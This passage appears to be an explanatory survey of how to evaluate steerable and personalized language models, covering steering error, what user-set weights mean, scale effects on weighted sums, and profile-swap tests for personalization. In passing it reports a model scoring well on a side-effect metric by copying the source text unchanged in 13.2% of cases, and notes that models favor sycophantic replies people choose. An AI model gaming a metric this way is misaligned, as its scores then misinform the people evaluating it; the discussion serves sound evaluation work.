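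Llama 3.3 70B had the best median side-effect score of any model, 0.718, so its typical rewrite scored about the same as the one in the example. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were better at changing the text by the right amount, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but size did little to reduce side effects. Some miscalibration was inevitable because the prompts indicated the size of the change only with "slightly", "much" or no modifier. The newest OpenAI model in the main comparison was GPT-4.1, from 2025, so current models may do better.

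Many side effects followed patterns common in ordinary writing. For example, texts that are harder to read are often more formal, and the models tended to change both together. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when the user wanted both attributes to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted opposite directions. A test that includes only common combinations would therefore make the model look easier to control than it is.

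Telling the model to change nothing else didn't solve the problem. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target helped, though doubling the number of attempts never reduced the median error by more than 0.031. Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce steering error on reading difficulty and formality. Training lowered the model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119 and its miscalibration from 0.986 to 0.294, but slightly raised its side-effect score, from 0.147 to 0.160.

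The side-effect score started low partly because the model copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases before training, and a copy has no side effects. The copying stopped after training. Evaluators should count unchanged replies separately so that a model doesn't get credit for copying.

Chang and colleagues also suggest that training made the two attributes more independent, because the gap in side effects between same-direction and opposite-direction requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. However, the gap shrank mainly because side effects worsened for same-direction requests, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. For opposite-direction requests, they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

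These measures need a target, which a weight doesn't provide unless it stands for a desired level. The evaluator could use the best available result at the new weights as the target, but the formulas would then treat keeping more brevity than expected as an error, which achieved utility doesn't do. The side-effect score covers only the attributes on the scales. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) goes beyond these attributes, comparing the adjusted model with the original on fluency, general ability and safety.

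### Choosing the grid

Testing a few extreme weight vectors takes little effort and is enough to catch weights that have no effect or the opposite of the intended one. With so few vectors, though, the results can easily fall in the correct order by chance. If the weights had no effect and scores varied at random, three results would be in the correct order one time in six, and six results one time in 720.

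Mousa and colleagues show how much the choice of weight vectors can affect the measured rank correlation. They first tested their controller with four weight vectors, one balanced and three that each gave 0.8 to one objective and 0.1 to each of the others. The average rank correlation was 0.662. With 100 weight vectors sampled across the full range, the same controller's average was 0.843.

Part of the difference may come from the ranking formula. In the small grid, each objective has weights of 0.8, 0.33, 0.1 and 0.1 across the four settings. Because two weights are tied, the correlation can't exceed 0.95 if all four scores differ. If the balanced setting then scored slightly higher than the 0.8 setting, the correlation would drop from 0.95 to 0.74. Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare correlations from different grids, and with very few settings it is better to show the scores themselves.

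With three or more objectives, a dense random sample of weights can give a correlation below 1 even for a model that responds perfectly. If Ben gives brevity a weight of 0.4, the length of his replies would still depend on whether he puts the rest on thoroughness, which pulls against brevity, or on warmth, which may not. Mousa and colleagues' plots show this kind of spread. Sweeping one weight at a time, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids this problem and is the better way to find out what each control does. But it misses unusual combinations, so a random sample is better for finding users whom the model serves badly.

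Evaluators should test the extremes of the weight range separately. The robot in *PROMO* fell in 7.5% of simulated runs overall, and the falls were concentrated near extreme weights. For a chatbot, the evaluator could check for refusals, empty replies and repetition at those weights.

Papers on language models often test small grids of weights and judge the results by eye. Luo and colleagues tested six weight vectors for helpfulness and humor, from all the weight on one to all the weight on the other, and plotted the fronts. Methods that stated the weights only in the prompt scored high but had poorly spread fronts, while methods that trained on the objectives had smoother ones. Such a plot shows how far the results spread, but it can't show whether raising an objective's weight lowers its score unless each point is labeled with its weights.

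*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control worsened as the requested behavior became more specific. A model that follows a weight for "formal" may not follow one for a particular kind of formality, so evaluators should test objectives at the level of detail that users will see.

### Small changes and differences between prompts

A control for setting weights can have many more steps than produce measurable differences in scores. The smallest useful step depends on how much the scores change with the weight and how much they vary between prompts.

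Suppose thoroughness scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts. If the evaluator uses one set of 100 prompts at the first weight vector and a different set of 100 at the second, the 95% margin of error for the difference in average scores is

1.96 × √(0.30²/100 + 0.30²/100) = 0.083

Using the same 100 prompts at both weight vectors lets the evaluator calculate the change for each prompt, which removes differences in prompt difficulty. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% margin of error for the average change is 1.96 × 0.10/√100, or about 0.02.

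The cooking assistant's thoroughness rises by 0.7 as its weight goes from 0.1 to 0.9. If the rise were steady across a large set of questions, each extra 0.1 of weight would add about 0.09. A test that uses different prompts at each weight could only just detect that change. A test that uses the same prompts at each weight could detect the effect of a weight change of slightly more than 0.02. Neither test could confirm that each 0.01 step on a slider has an effect. Even a difference detectable in an average may be too small for Ana to notice.

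Chang and colleagues used a related method, a regression that gave each source text its own baseline, to separate the influence of the source text from that of the request. They then examined the changes that neither the text nor the request explained. The attributes were correlated differently in these changes than in the source texts, which suggests that the language model itself was linking some attributes.

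Averages can also hide prompts on which raising a weight lowers the corresponding score. If raising the thoroughness weight increases the thoroughness score by 0.5 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 30, the average still rises by 0.2, and the rank correlation between the weight and the average score could be 1. The evaluator should also report the share of prompts on which the score moved in the intended direction, which is 70% in this example.

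## Interpreting the weights in a weighted sum

A model can respond to its weights in the right order and still surprise the person who set them. Suppose a new user, Carla, sets thoroughness to 70% and brevity to 30%. She may mean importance, so that one unit of thoroughness is worth 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 units of brevity. She may mean a target level, and want replies that score 0.7 and 0.3. Or she may mean a share, and want thoroughness to make up 70% of the total score. The three readings can favor different replies:

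| Reply | Thoroughness | Brevity | Weighted sum | Distance from (0.7, 0.3) | Thoroughness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guide | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 82% |
| Shorter guide | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0 | 70% |
| Rambling half-answer | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 70% |

If Carla means importance, she should get the full guide. If she has a target, she should get the shorter guide. If she means a share, the half-answer is as good as the shorter guide, which is a reason to doubt that many people mean a share.

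Carla's 0.7 for thoroughness could mean how much thoroughness matters to her or how thorough she wants replies to be. An evaluator can check by asking whether she would like a reply that scores above 0.7 on thoroughness without being longer. She should say yes if she meant importance, but she may say no if she meant a target.

Papers usually define the weights as importance, as *Preference Orchestrator* and *Meta-Aligner* (2026) do. *One Model for All*, by He and colleagues, also calls each weight the importance of an objective, but its training penalty makes the weight partly a target. The penalty applies to the squared gap between the weights and the average normalized rewards, and only once that gap passes a threshold. The paper describes the penalty as an approximation to a measure that compares only the proportions of the two vectors, so it also treats the weights as shares.

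The target of (0.7, 0.3) corresponds to below-average rewards on both objectives. The normalization gives an average reward a value of 1, and each standard deviation above or below the average changes that by 0.5. To hit the target exactly, the model would have to score 0.6 standard deviations below average on the first objective and 1.4 below on the second. The weighted sum in the same training objective pushes both scores up, so training has to compromise between raising the scores and matching the target.

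He et al. used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to check whether the mix of rewards shifts in the same order as the weights. Because tau compares only order, it can't show whether a weight of 0.7 produces a 0.7 share of that mix. Their model scored a perfect 1.00 on both pairs of objectives. Separately trained models also scored 1.00, though on only five weight vectors. All the rewards came from reward models, and the researchers acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

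The same weights may also need conversion before a model uses them. Lee and colleagues note that Bone Soups trains its specialists on mixtures of objectives and corrects for this when merging them. For example, if the specialists were trained at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), merging them at 83% and 17% would give an average of about (0.7, 0.3), which matches Carla's weights.

### Scales and ranges

As with expected utility, the scale of the scores can decide which response wins. With Carla's weights, a response scoring (0.9, 0.2) beats one scoring (0.3, 0.7) by 0.69 to 0.42, but if the developer multiplies the brevity scores by 10, the first response loses by 1.23 to 2.31. To restore the old ranking, the developer would have to divide the brevity weight by 10, which gives weights of about (0.96, 0.04) after normalizing.

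*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) showed how the scale of rewards affects training on a weighted sum. A simulated agent could go right (best for the first objective), left (best for the second) or up (a compromise). Trained agents went up with weights of (0.5, 0.5), right with (0.9, 0.1) and left with (0.1, 0.9). After the researchers multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, agents went right even with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9).

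The researchers' method replaces the weights with limits on how far each objective can change the agent's behavior at each training step. These limits don't depend on the size of the rewards, so the agents made the same choices after the rescaling. In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while saving energy. When the researchers multiplied the energy penalty by 10, agents trained with the limits still ran well, but agents trained on weighted sums no longer did. However, giving speed a limit five times as large as energy's makes speed more influential without setting how much energy an extra metre per second is worth.

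Weights also depend on how much each attribute can vary. In their 1976 decision analysis textbook, Keeney and Raiffa ask people to imagine every attribute at its worst level and choose which ones they would rather raise to the best. Parnell and Trainor (2009) quote this passage in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* to support swing weights, which reflect both an attribute's importance and its range. They argue that importance weights, which ignore the range, have no mathematical definition.

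Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the example of someone choosing an apartment who values a cut in rent from $300 to $280 as much as a cut in the distance to work from 15 miles to 5. Each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best, and on these scales the rent cut is worth 10 points and the shorter distance 50. Rent therefore needs five times the weight of distance. But if the worst and best distances had been 15 and 5 miles, the shorter distance would be worth 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight, even though the person's tastes were the same.

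The same problem arises when a developer rescales each scorer's output so that the model's worst result gets 0 and its best gets 1. If a new model covers twice the range of thoroughness, one rescaled unit represents twice as much thoroughness. Carla's weights would have to change from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.82, 0.18) to keep her exchange rate the same.

Training can change the scale too. A common reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into computer programs, explains that if a developer adds up the rewards before this comparison, the ones that vary most can dominate despite their weights. A variant called GDPO normalizes each reward separately first, so a weight applies to one standard deviation among the sampled responses instead of one unit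 of the score. If thoroughness has a standard deviation of 0.20 on one prompt and brevity 0.05, Carla's weights become 0.7/0.20 = 3.5 per unit of thoroughness and 0.3/0.05 = 6 per unit of brevity. A unit of brevity then counts for more than a unit of thoroughness on that prompt, and the ratio could be quite different on another.

Most methods also subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, as Kim and colleagues do. Multiplying all the scores by 10 therefore changes the model's behavior, even though the exchange rate stays the same. With the standard form of penalty, the ideal model satisfies

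odds of reply A over reply B = original odds × e^(difference in weighted sums / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With Carla's weights, the full guide beats the paragraph by 0.69 to 0.60. If the original model was equally likely to write either and β is 0.1, the ideal model favors the guide by 2.5 to 1. If the scores were ten times as large, it would favor the guide by about 8,000 to 1.

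### A weight that seems to do nothing

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that large changes in a weight can have almost no effect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Cutting it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a difficult maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

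The researchers think the model optimizes for the length reward whatever its weight because that reward is much easier to earn. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers, which made the weights' effects more predictable. After that change, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

Their results also fit a different explanation, in which the weights were working as intended. With the original length reward, the GDPO-trained model solved 53.1% of the AIME problems and exceeded the length limit in 0.2% of responses. With the conditional reward, it solved 57.7% and exceeded the limit in 12.3%. The second result is 4.6 points better on accuracy and 12.1 points worse on compliance, so it has a higher original weighted sum only if the length weight is below 4.6/12.1 = 0.38. If a model perfectly maximized that sum and could choose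 only between these two results, it would stay with the first at length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 and switch to the second before the weight fell to 0.25. This calculation uses only one set of test problems, so difficulty may still be part of the explanation. Under either explanation, a user who halved the length weight would not get noticeably longer answers.

### Compromises that no weights select

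Suppose a model can give three replies, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third has a weighted sum of 0.4 whatever the weights, while at least one of the others always has 0.5 or more. No weights select the third reply, although it is on the Pareto front and may be the only useful one for someone who needs a bit of both. If it scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest weighted sum for thoroughness weights between 0.4 and 0.6. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that weighted sums miss any result on a part of the front that curves inward.

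Even when the front curves outward, equal steps in the weights can produce very unequal steps in the results. Suppose the best available brevity is always 1 minus the square of thoroughness. The weighted sum then selects these results:

| Weight on thoroughness | Thoroughness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Moving a slider from 0.5 to 0.75 removes all the brevity, and moving it further has no effect. Carla's 70% would already give her the most thorough and least brief reply available.

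In 1998, Das and Dennis presented normal boundary intersection, a method that avoids this problem. For two objectives, it draws a straight line between the two extreme results, marks evenly spaced points along it, and searches outward from each point until it reaches the front. They proved that the results are evenly spread and don't depend on the scales of the scores. A slider built this way would come closer to what people probably expect of a halfway setting. In their lecture notes, de Weck and Willcox warn that if the front curves inward enough, some results may not be Pareto-optimal, so the user of the method has to filter them out.

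Abdolmaleki and colleagues' results on Deep Sea Treasure illustrate the uneven coverage. In this standard test, an agent weighs the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The researchers tried 101 evenly spaced weightings. All but three runs found the best result for their weights, but together they found only eight of the ten best trade-offs. The researchers expect that better-chosen weights would have found all ten. Their own method found all ten, but with 303 settings.

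### Averages that hide extremes

A model could also reach a balanced average without ever giving a balanced reply. If it alternates between replies scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1), its average is (0.5, 0.5). On a plot of average scores, it looks better than a model whose replies all score a compromise of (0.4, 0.4).

To see the difference, suppose a user judges each reply by its weaker quality, so that utility is the lower of the two scores. An evaluator can average the scores first and then calculate the utility, or calculate each response's utility first and then average:

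| Model | Utility of the average scores | Average utility of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between extremes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always compromises | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average-first calculation favors the alternating model, although this user would find all its replies useless. With a weighted sum, the two calculations always give the same result, so achieved utility can't reveal the problem.

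Published methods differ in when they average. Williams combines the scores for each response before averaging, whereas the formula in He et al. compares the weights with rewards already averaged over all prompts. A model that alternated between normalized rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would therefore satisfy that formula perfectly for a target of (0.5, 0.5).

Even a well-trained model will probably alternate somewhat between the two extremes. Under the penalty formula above, the ideal model would write each extreme 42% of the time and the compromise 16% of the time, given equal weights, equal starting probabilities and a β of 0.1.

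Response-first is usually better for a chatbot, because people read one reply at a time. But variation between prompts can be useful, since a user's tastes may depend on the question. Evaluators should generate several replies to each prompt and plot each reply's scores separately. If the scores for the same prompt fall into two distant groups, the model is alternating between two kinds of reply. If the scores are similar within each prompt but differ between prompts, the model may be adapting to the question.

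### When different weights fit the same choices

When two objectives rise and fall together, a user's choices reveal little about their relative weights. Suppose Carla chooses a reply scoring 0.8 on both thoroughness and accuracy over one scoring 0.5 on both. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) on thoroughness and accuracy predict this choice equally well, because both give her chosen reply a weighted sum 0.3 higher. The weights matter when the model must choose between a long reply with mistakes, scoring (0.9, 0.3), and a short correct one, scoring (0.4, 0.9). The first set of weights favors the long reply by 0.84 to 0.45, and the second favors the short one by 0.85 to 0.36.

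In real data, two objectives are rarely perfectly correlated, but even partial correlation makes their estimated weights less precise. If the differences between replies on the two objectives have correlation ρ, an evaluator needs roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many choices to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated objectives. That is about 2.8 times as many when ρ is 0.8 and ten times as many when it is 0.95. The correlation may be a real property of the replies, or it may come from a halo effect in the scorers.

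Correlation may also explain why Williams found that very different ways of combining scores for about a dozen qualities, from a weighted sum to using only the lowest score, predicted people's choices about equally well. When Williams trained small models with each method and had GPT-4-Turbo compare their responses, the differences were no larger than noise. Several of the qualities were strongly correlated, so a response that scored well under one method probably scored well under most of the others.

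The sycophancy scorer, which Williams trained to favor less sycophantic responses, was an exception. It correlated only weakly with the others and was the only one to get a negative weight, because people tended to choose the more sycophantic response. A developer may have good reason to set that weight to zero or make it positive, but the weights would then no longer describe people's choices.

Before interpreting fitted weights, an evaluator should check which other weights fit nearly as well. If all weights from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.2) predict the user's choices about equally accurately, reporting only (0.6, 0.4) is misleading. To narrow the range, the evaluator can collect more choices between pairs of replies where one reply is better on the first objective and the other is better on the second.

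### Thresholds and strict priorities

Some preferences don't fit a weighted sum at all. Suppose Ben wants replies that score at least 0.5 on thoroughness and, beyond that, are as brief as possible. He would make these two choices:

1. He prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.9), because the second reply isn't thorough enough. In a weighted sum, this requires a thoroughness weight above 0.8.
2. He prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.4), because both are thorough enough and the first is briefer. This requires a thoroughness weight below 0.2.

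No weights satisfy both conditions. An evaluator can use pairs like these to test for a threshold, repeating them to check that a contradiction didn't come from a careless answer.

Another example is a strict priority, such as always wanting the more accurate reply and using brevity only to break ties. As Vamplew and colleagues point out, no single number can represent this ordering. With any fixed weights, a large enough gain in brevity can outweigh a small loss of accuracy. Coarse scores reduce the problem in practice. If accuracy comes in steps of 0.1 and brevity runs from 0 to 1, an accuracy weight above 0.91 always puts accuracy first.

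Researchers have proposed several other ways to combine scores. Williams tested most of the methods below, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* lists the Tchebycheff method among the alternatives for language models. All the examples treat the two objectives equally.

| Method | Calculation | Extreme reply (1, 0) | Compromise (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Average of the scores | 0.50 | 0.40 |
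| Worst case | Lowest score | 0 | 0.40 |
| Soft worst case | Average that gives low scores more weight (temperature 1) | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Bernoulli–Nash | Geometric mean of the scores | 0 | 0.40 |
| Tchebycheff | Largest weighted shortfall from a perfect 1; lower is better | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Every method except the weighted sum selects the compromise. The Tchebycheff method can also be personalized. It selects the compromise when the thoroughness weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, and one of the extremes outside that range. But its weights apply to shortfalls, so a weight of 0.7 doesn't imply the same exchange rate as in a weighted sum.

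These methods have their own scale problems. The worst-case method needs the scorers to use comparable scales, because otherwise the scorer with the smallest numbers determines the result. The Bernoulli–Nash method gives the same ranking when scores are rescaled, but it doesn't work with negative scores, which reward models often produce.

The conditional reward that Liu, Dong and colleagues used fits Ben's threshold better. If brevity counts only when thoroughness is at least 0.5, weights of (0.1, 0.9) give the reply at (0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.50. The two alternatives score 0.04 and 0.45, so Ben gets the reply he wants in both comparisons. The developer still has to know that he has a threshold and where it is.

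### Testing what the weights mean

One test is to recover known weights from the model's output. The evaluator gives the model weights, such as (0.7, 0.3), and works out which weights would make its replies the best available. Often a range of weights fits. In the bean example, the full guide is best at any thoroughness weight above 0.57, so an evaluator who sees the guide can't tell whether the weight was 0.7 or 0.95.

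The model's probabilities can give a more exact answer. Under the penalty formula, the shift in the log-odds between two replies, compared with the original model, equals the difference in their weighted sums divided by β. Suppose the log-odds shift by 0.9 towards the guide over the paragraph and by 1.9 towards the paragraph over the single line:

0.3 × b1 − 0.4 × b2 = 0.9

0.4 × b1 − 0.3 × b2 = 1.9

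The solution is b1 = 7 and b2 = 3, which gives the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3. With real replies, the evaluator would find the best fit across many pairs. If the recovered weights were (0.55, 0.45), the model's replies would reflect different priorities from the ones Carla entered. Such a mismatch is likely in a system like Luo and colleagues', which shifts weight towards neglected objectives as it generates a reply.

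Recovering the weights shows only that the model uses the numbers as intended. The evaluator also has to compare the model's exchange rate between qualities with the user's. On a smooth front, the weighted sum is highest where the brevity lost per unit of thoroughness gained equals thoroughness's weight divided by brevity's. In the table of evenly spaced weights above, equal weights lead to (0.50, 0.75), where a small gain in thoroughness reduces brevity by the same amount. If Carla's exchange rate were also one to one, she would prefer this reply to others on either side of it along the front. If she consistently chose the more thorough neighbor, equal weights would undervalue thoroughness for her. The neighbors should be far enough away for her to notice the difference, since people choose inconsistently between replies that are nearly as good as each other.

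Evaluators can check the software by multiplying one scorer's output by 10, dividing its weight by 10, and confirming that the model still picks the same replies. They can then restore the original weight, keep the multiplied output, and count how many choices change. This shows how much an unnoticed change in a scorer's scale could affect the results. Evaluators can run both checks on the scoring by re-ranking stored replies, which takes little compute but doesn't test for scale effects in training. Developers should publish the scorers' ranges along with the weights.

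The most direct test is to ask people to predict what a weight will do. Carla sees a reply written at equal weights, and the evaluator tells her that the weight on thoroughness will rise to 70%. She sees two new replies to the same prompt, one written at the new setting and one at another, and picks the one she thinks came from the new setting. If she were guessing, she would get at least 15 of 20 trials right only about 2% of the time. Some trials should compare increases of different sizes, because people may know which way a slider changes the replies but not by how much.

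Human studies of this kind seem rare. The closest evidence, from research on other decisions, isn't encouraging. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, then changed the range of one attribute and asked for the weights again. Although instructed to take ranges into account, the students didn't adjust their weights correctly. In a second experiment, the researchers used cars with only two attributes, doubled the range of one, and asked directly whether the weights should change. Most participants thought they shouldn't.

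*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that people adjusted their weights too little when attribute ranges changed, although the error was smaller when researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly. Asking people to compare swings from each attribute's worst level to its best also reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

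Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people have a plausible range in mind and stick to it. If so, Carla's 70% refers to the replies she imagines, which may be nothing like the ones the model can write. A sample reply at each end of the slider would at least show her the real range.

### Treating weights as controls

A developer could argue that users don't need to know what the weights mean if they can adjust a slider until they like the result, much as people set a toaster by trial and error without knowing what its numbers mean. Similarly, He et al. suggest having a separate component translate ordinary language into weights, so that users never see the numbers. Imprecise weights can also be useful. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a consulting firm that weighted its goals without explicitly considering their ranges. Keeney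 lists this as a shortcoming, but the firm's leaders still found the result a big improvement on goals they had discussed only informally.

This defence is reasonable when the user can see the results and adjust the setting. An evaluator can test it by having people adjust the slider until they are satisfied, starting once from 0.1 and once from 0.9. If they end up with similar replies both times, the control works for them, regardless of what the numbers mean. If the final replies stay close to those they started with, the chosen setting is weak evidence of their preferences.

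The defence is weaker when nobody makes those adjustments, as when a system estimates weights from past choices, asks for them once during setup, or reuses saved weights after the scorer changes. In the last case, Carla's 0.7 could produce different replies than before. Adjusting the weights also cannot reach a compromise that the weighted sum never selects.

People could instead compare replies from a short menu of models like Kim and colleagues' and pick one without seeing any weights. The menu can include compromises that no choice of weights would select, provided the developer can produce them another way. Comparing replies takes more reading than setting a slider, and a choice made on one topic may not suit another, so the samples should cover several kinds of prompt. These choices also give evaluators a better standard than slider settings, because the user has seen what each option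 delivers.

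## Predicting choices the user has not yet made

Most tests of personalization don't ask what a weight means. The evaluator gives a system some of a user's choices, hides the others, and counts how many of the hidden choices the system predicts. If Ana has compared 30 pairs of replies, the evaluator might use 20 to estimate her weights or write her profile and keep 10 for the test. The system scores both replies in each test pair and predicts that she chose the one with the higher score:

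accuracy = (test pairs where the reply Ana chose scores higher) / (all test pairs)

Random guessing would predict 50% of the choices correctly. The score is the weighted sum if the system uses weights and r(x, y, u) if it uses a personal reward model, so the same test works for both. The test checks whether the scorers and the weights or profile together represent the user. It can't show whether the assistant's own responses suit her, because the system only ranks replies that already exist.

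### Which choices to hide

What a good score means depends on how the hidden choices differ from those the system learned from.

| Hidden choices | What good accuracy establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same users, random other prompts | The system can predict familiar people on familiar subjects | Whether it learned their tastes or just their usual subjects |
| Same users, new topics or kinds of text | Tastes carry over from one subject to another | Whether it works for anyone else |
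| Same users, later dates | Past choices predict future ones, as real use requires | Whether it works for anyone else |
| New users, a few choices each | The method can learn a stranger's tastes quickly | How well it would do with a long history |

Splitting preference pairs at random can easily leak test answers into the training data. A PRISM participant who rates four replies to one prompt produces six pairs. If the training set includes the participant's preferences for reply A over B and B over C, the system can infer the preference for A over C in the test set without having learned anything about the participant's tastes. The evaluator should therefore keep all pairs from one conversation together, in either the training set or the test set.

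Splitting each user's data by date prevents a system from using later choices to predict earlier ones. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, put each person's conversations in order and used the first half for learning, the next 20% for tuning and the last 30% for testing. They also tested on different people from those used to develop the method. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, likewise drew a user's history only from earlier turns.

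Separating training users from test users matters because a model may memorize individuals. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to recognize personal writing styles and tested it on authors who were not in its training data. A harder test used blog posts, interviews and chat logs, whereas the training data were news articles, emails and essays. That test had 439 pairs but only three authors, so it is weak evidence about authors in general.

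Leakage can also come from a model's earlier training. Ryan and colleagues found that written descriptions of users improved the predictions of most language models they tried, but not those of Gemini 2.5 on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They suspect that Gemini's training data included those votes, which are public.

A single accuracy figure for new users doesn't show how much data the system had to learn from. In Ryan and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.3 70B, each additional choice from an Arena user raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points between 2 and 15 choices. Plotting accuracy against the number of choices shows how many a new user would have to make before seeing a benefit.

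### What to compare the accuracy with

Suppose a system gets these invented results on the same test pairs:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | 72% |
| A stranger's profile | 71% |
| No profile | 70% |

A report of "72% accuracy at predicting individual preferences" would be true but misleading, since the model scores 70% with no information about the individual, and chance is 50%. Adding a profile raises accuracy by two points. One of those points remains even when the profile belongs to someone else, perhaps because any profile shows the model what kinds of things people care about. Both points may matter to a provider deciding whether to store profiles, but only the point that requires Ana's own profile is evidence that the system knows her tastes.

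Even the two-point gain may not justify personalization. If a stronger pooled model gets 73%, the provider would do better to improve the shared model. This is realistic, since in the PRISM reanalysis a more flexible pooled model improved accuracy far more than any kind of personal information did.

Pooled models have also beaten purpose-built personal ones. Ryan and colleagues tested three earlier personal reward models on their PRISM pairs, using Llama 3.1 8B, and the best got 58.2%. A pooled reward model trained on the same dataset got 64.3%. Adding descriptions of the users to the pooled model improved it in only three of six comparisons across datasets and model sizes, always by less than the margin of error. The pooled model had an advantage, though, because it could learn from people who had made too few choices for the personal methods to use.

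*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on PRISM. With one test pair from each new user, the pooled model scored 77.9% and the personal models scored 52.8% to 74.3%. With all of the new users' test pairs, the pooled model scored 64.5% and the best personal model 62.7%, so the pooled model's lead fell from 3.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

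A system that uses weights should similarly be compared with the single weight vector that best predicts everyone's choices. Beating equal weights isn't enough, since they may suit hardly anyone. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, makes this comparison and also swaps weights between users. A swap can lower accuracy even when personal weights do no better than the best shared ones, so the evaluator needs both comparisons.

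The baseline should also get the same amount of compute as the personalized model. Zhang and colleagues gained about 3% by having their model score each reply several times for the user and several times as if for similar users, then averaging the scores. Averaging might also help a pooled model, and a gain that comes from similar users' tastes isn't evidence that the model has learned this user's tastes.

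### How the swap test can mislead

A stranger's profile differs from Ana's in subject as well as taste. If Ana mostly asks about cooking and the stranger about tax, the stranger's profile may make the model less accurate on a cooking question even though both people like thorough replies. The drop in accuracy would then overstate how well the model captures Ana's tastes.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev et al., 2026) measured this problem on a simpler task, in which a model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories using six articles from the user's history. The evaluation covered 1,605 articles from 323 users.

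| History given to the model | Accuracy | Lead of the user's own history (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, with the model trained on histories | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

In the ordinary swap test, replacing a user's own history with a random one lowers the score by 10.1 points, but a model trained and tested without histories scores only 2.3 points below the model given the user's own history. Most of the 10.1-point drop therefore comes from the random history making predictions worse. Much of that effect is due to subject matter, because giving the model only the category labels of the six articles in the history, without their text, reproduced 86% of the gap between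 own and random histories. Removing the history from a model trained with one also lowers its score, so the baseline without a profile needs to be trained separately.

A user's own history gave an advantage of 3.2 points over a similar user's history for people in the training data, but 0.65 points for new people (95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2). Part of the apparent personalization may therefore have come from recognizing users from the training data.

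Another experiment by Romanova and colleagues supports this suspicion. They trained models with each user permanently paired with a similar stranger's history. These models reached 78.9% accuracy, almost as high as models trained on the right histories, and switching to the users' own histories lowered accuracy to 76.1%. The models may have used the stranger's history simply to identify the user. A swap test should therefore exchange profiles only at test time.

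News categories aren't preferences, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to chatbots. Evaluators can still apply the remedy by swapping in profiles increasingly similar to the user's own and measuring how much of the advantage remains. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a series of such swaps, ranging from replacing one record with another user's record on similar content to replacing the whole profile.

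Another useful check is to vary the amount of personal data. *PersonaJudge* (2026) gives a language model examples of one rater's judgments and asks it to predict that rater's other judgments. With only one example, the model did almost no better using the rater's own judgments than using other raters', but the advantage grew with the number of examples. The rater's own examples gave better predictions for 20 of 21 raters on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. Since both versions had the same number of examples, the growing gap is good evidence that the model was learning something about individuals.

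Profile swaps can also test a model judge that compares responses on a user's behalf. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a judge given no information about the user preferred the response written without the user's profile 62.5% of the time. Giving the judge the user's true profile lowered this to 54.8%. Replacing that profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of the 7.7-point drop, so around three points came from having any profile.

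### Where the benchmarks get their users

Three benchmarks with confusingly similar names have different kinds of users:

| Benchmark | Source of preferences | Size |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Random mixtures of ten reward models | 10,402 prompts with eight responses each |
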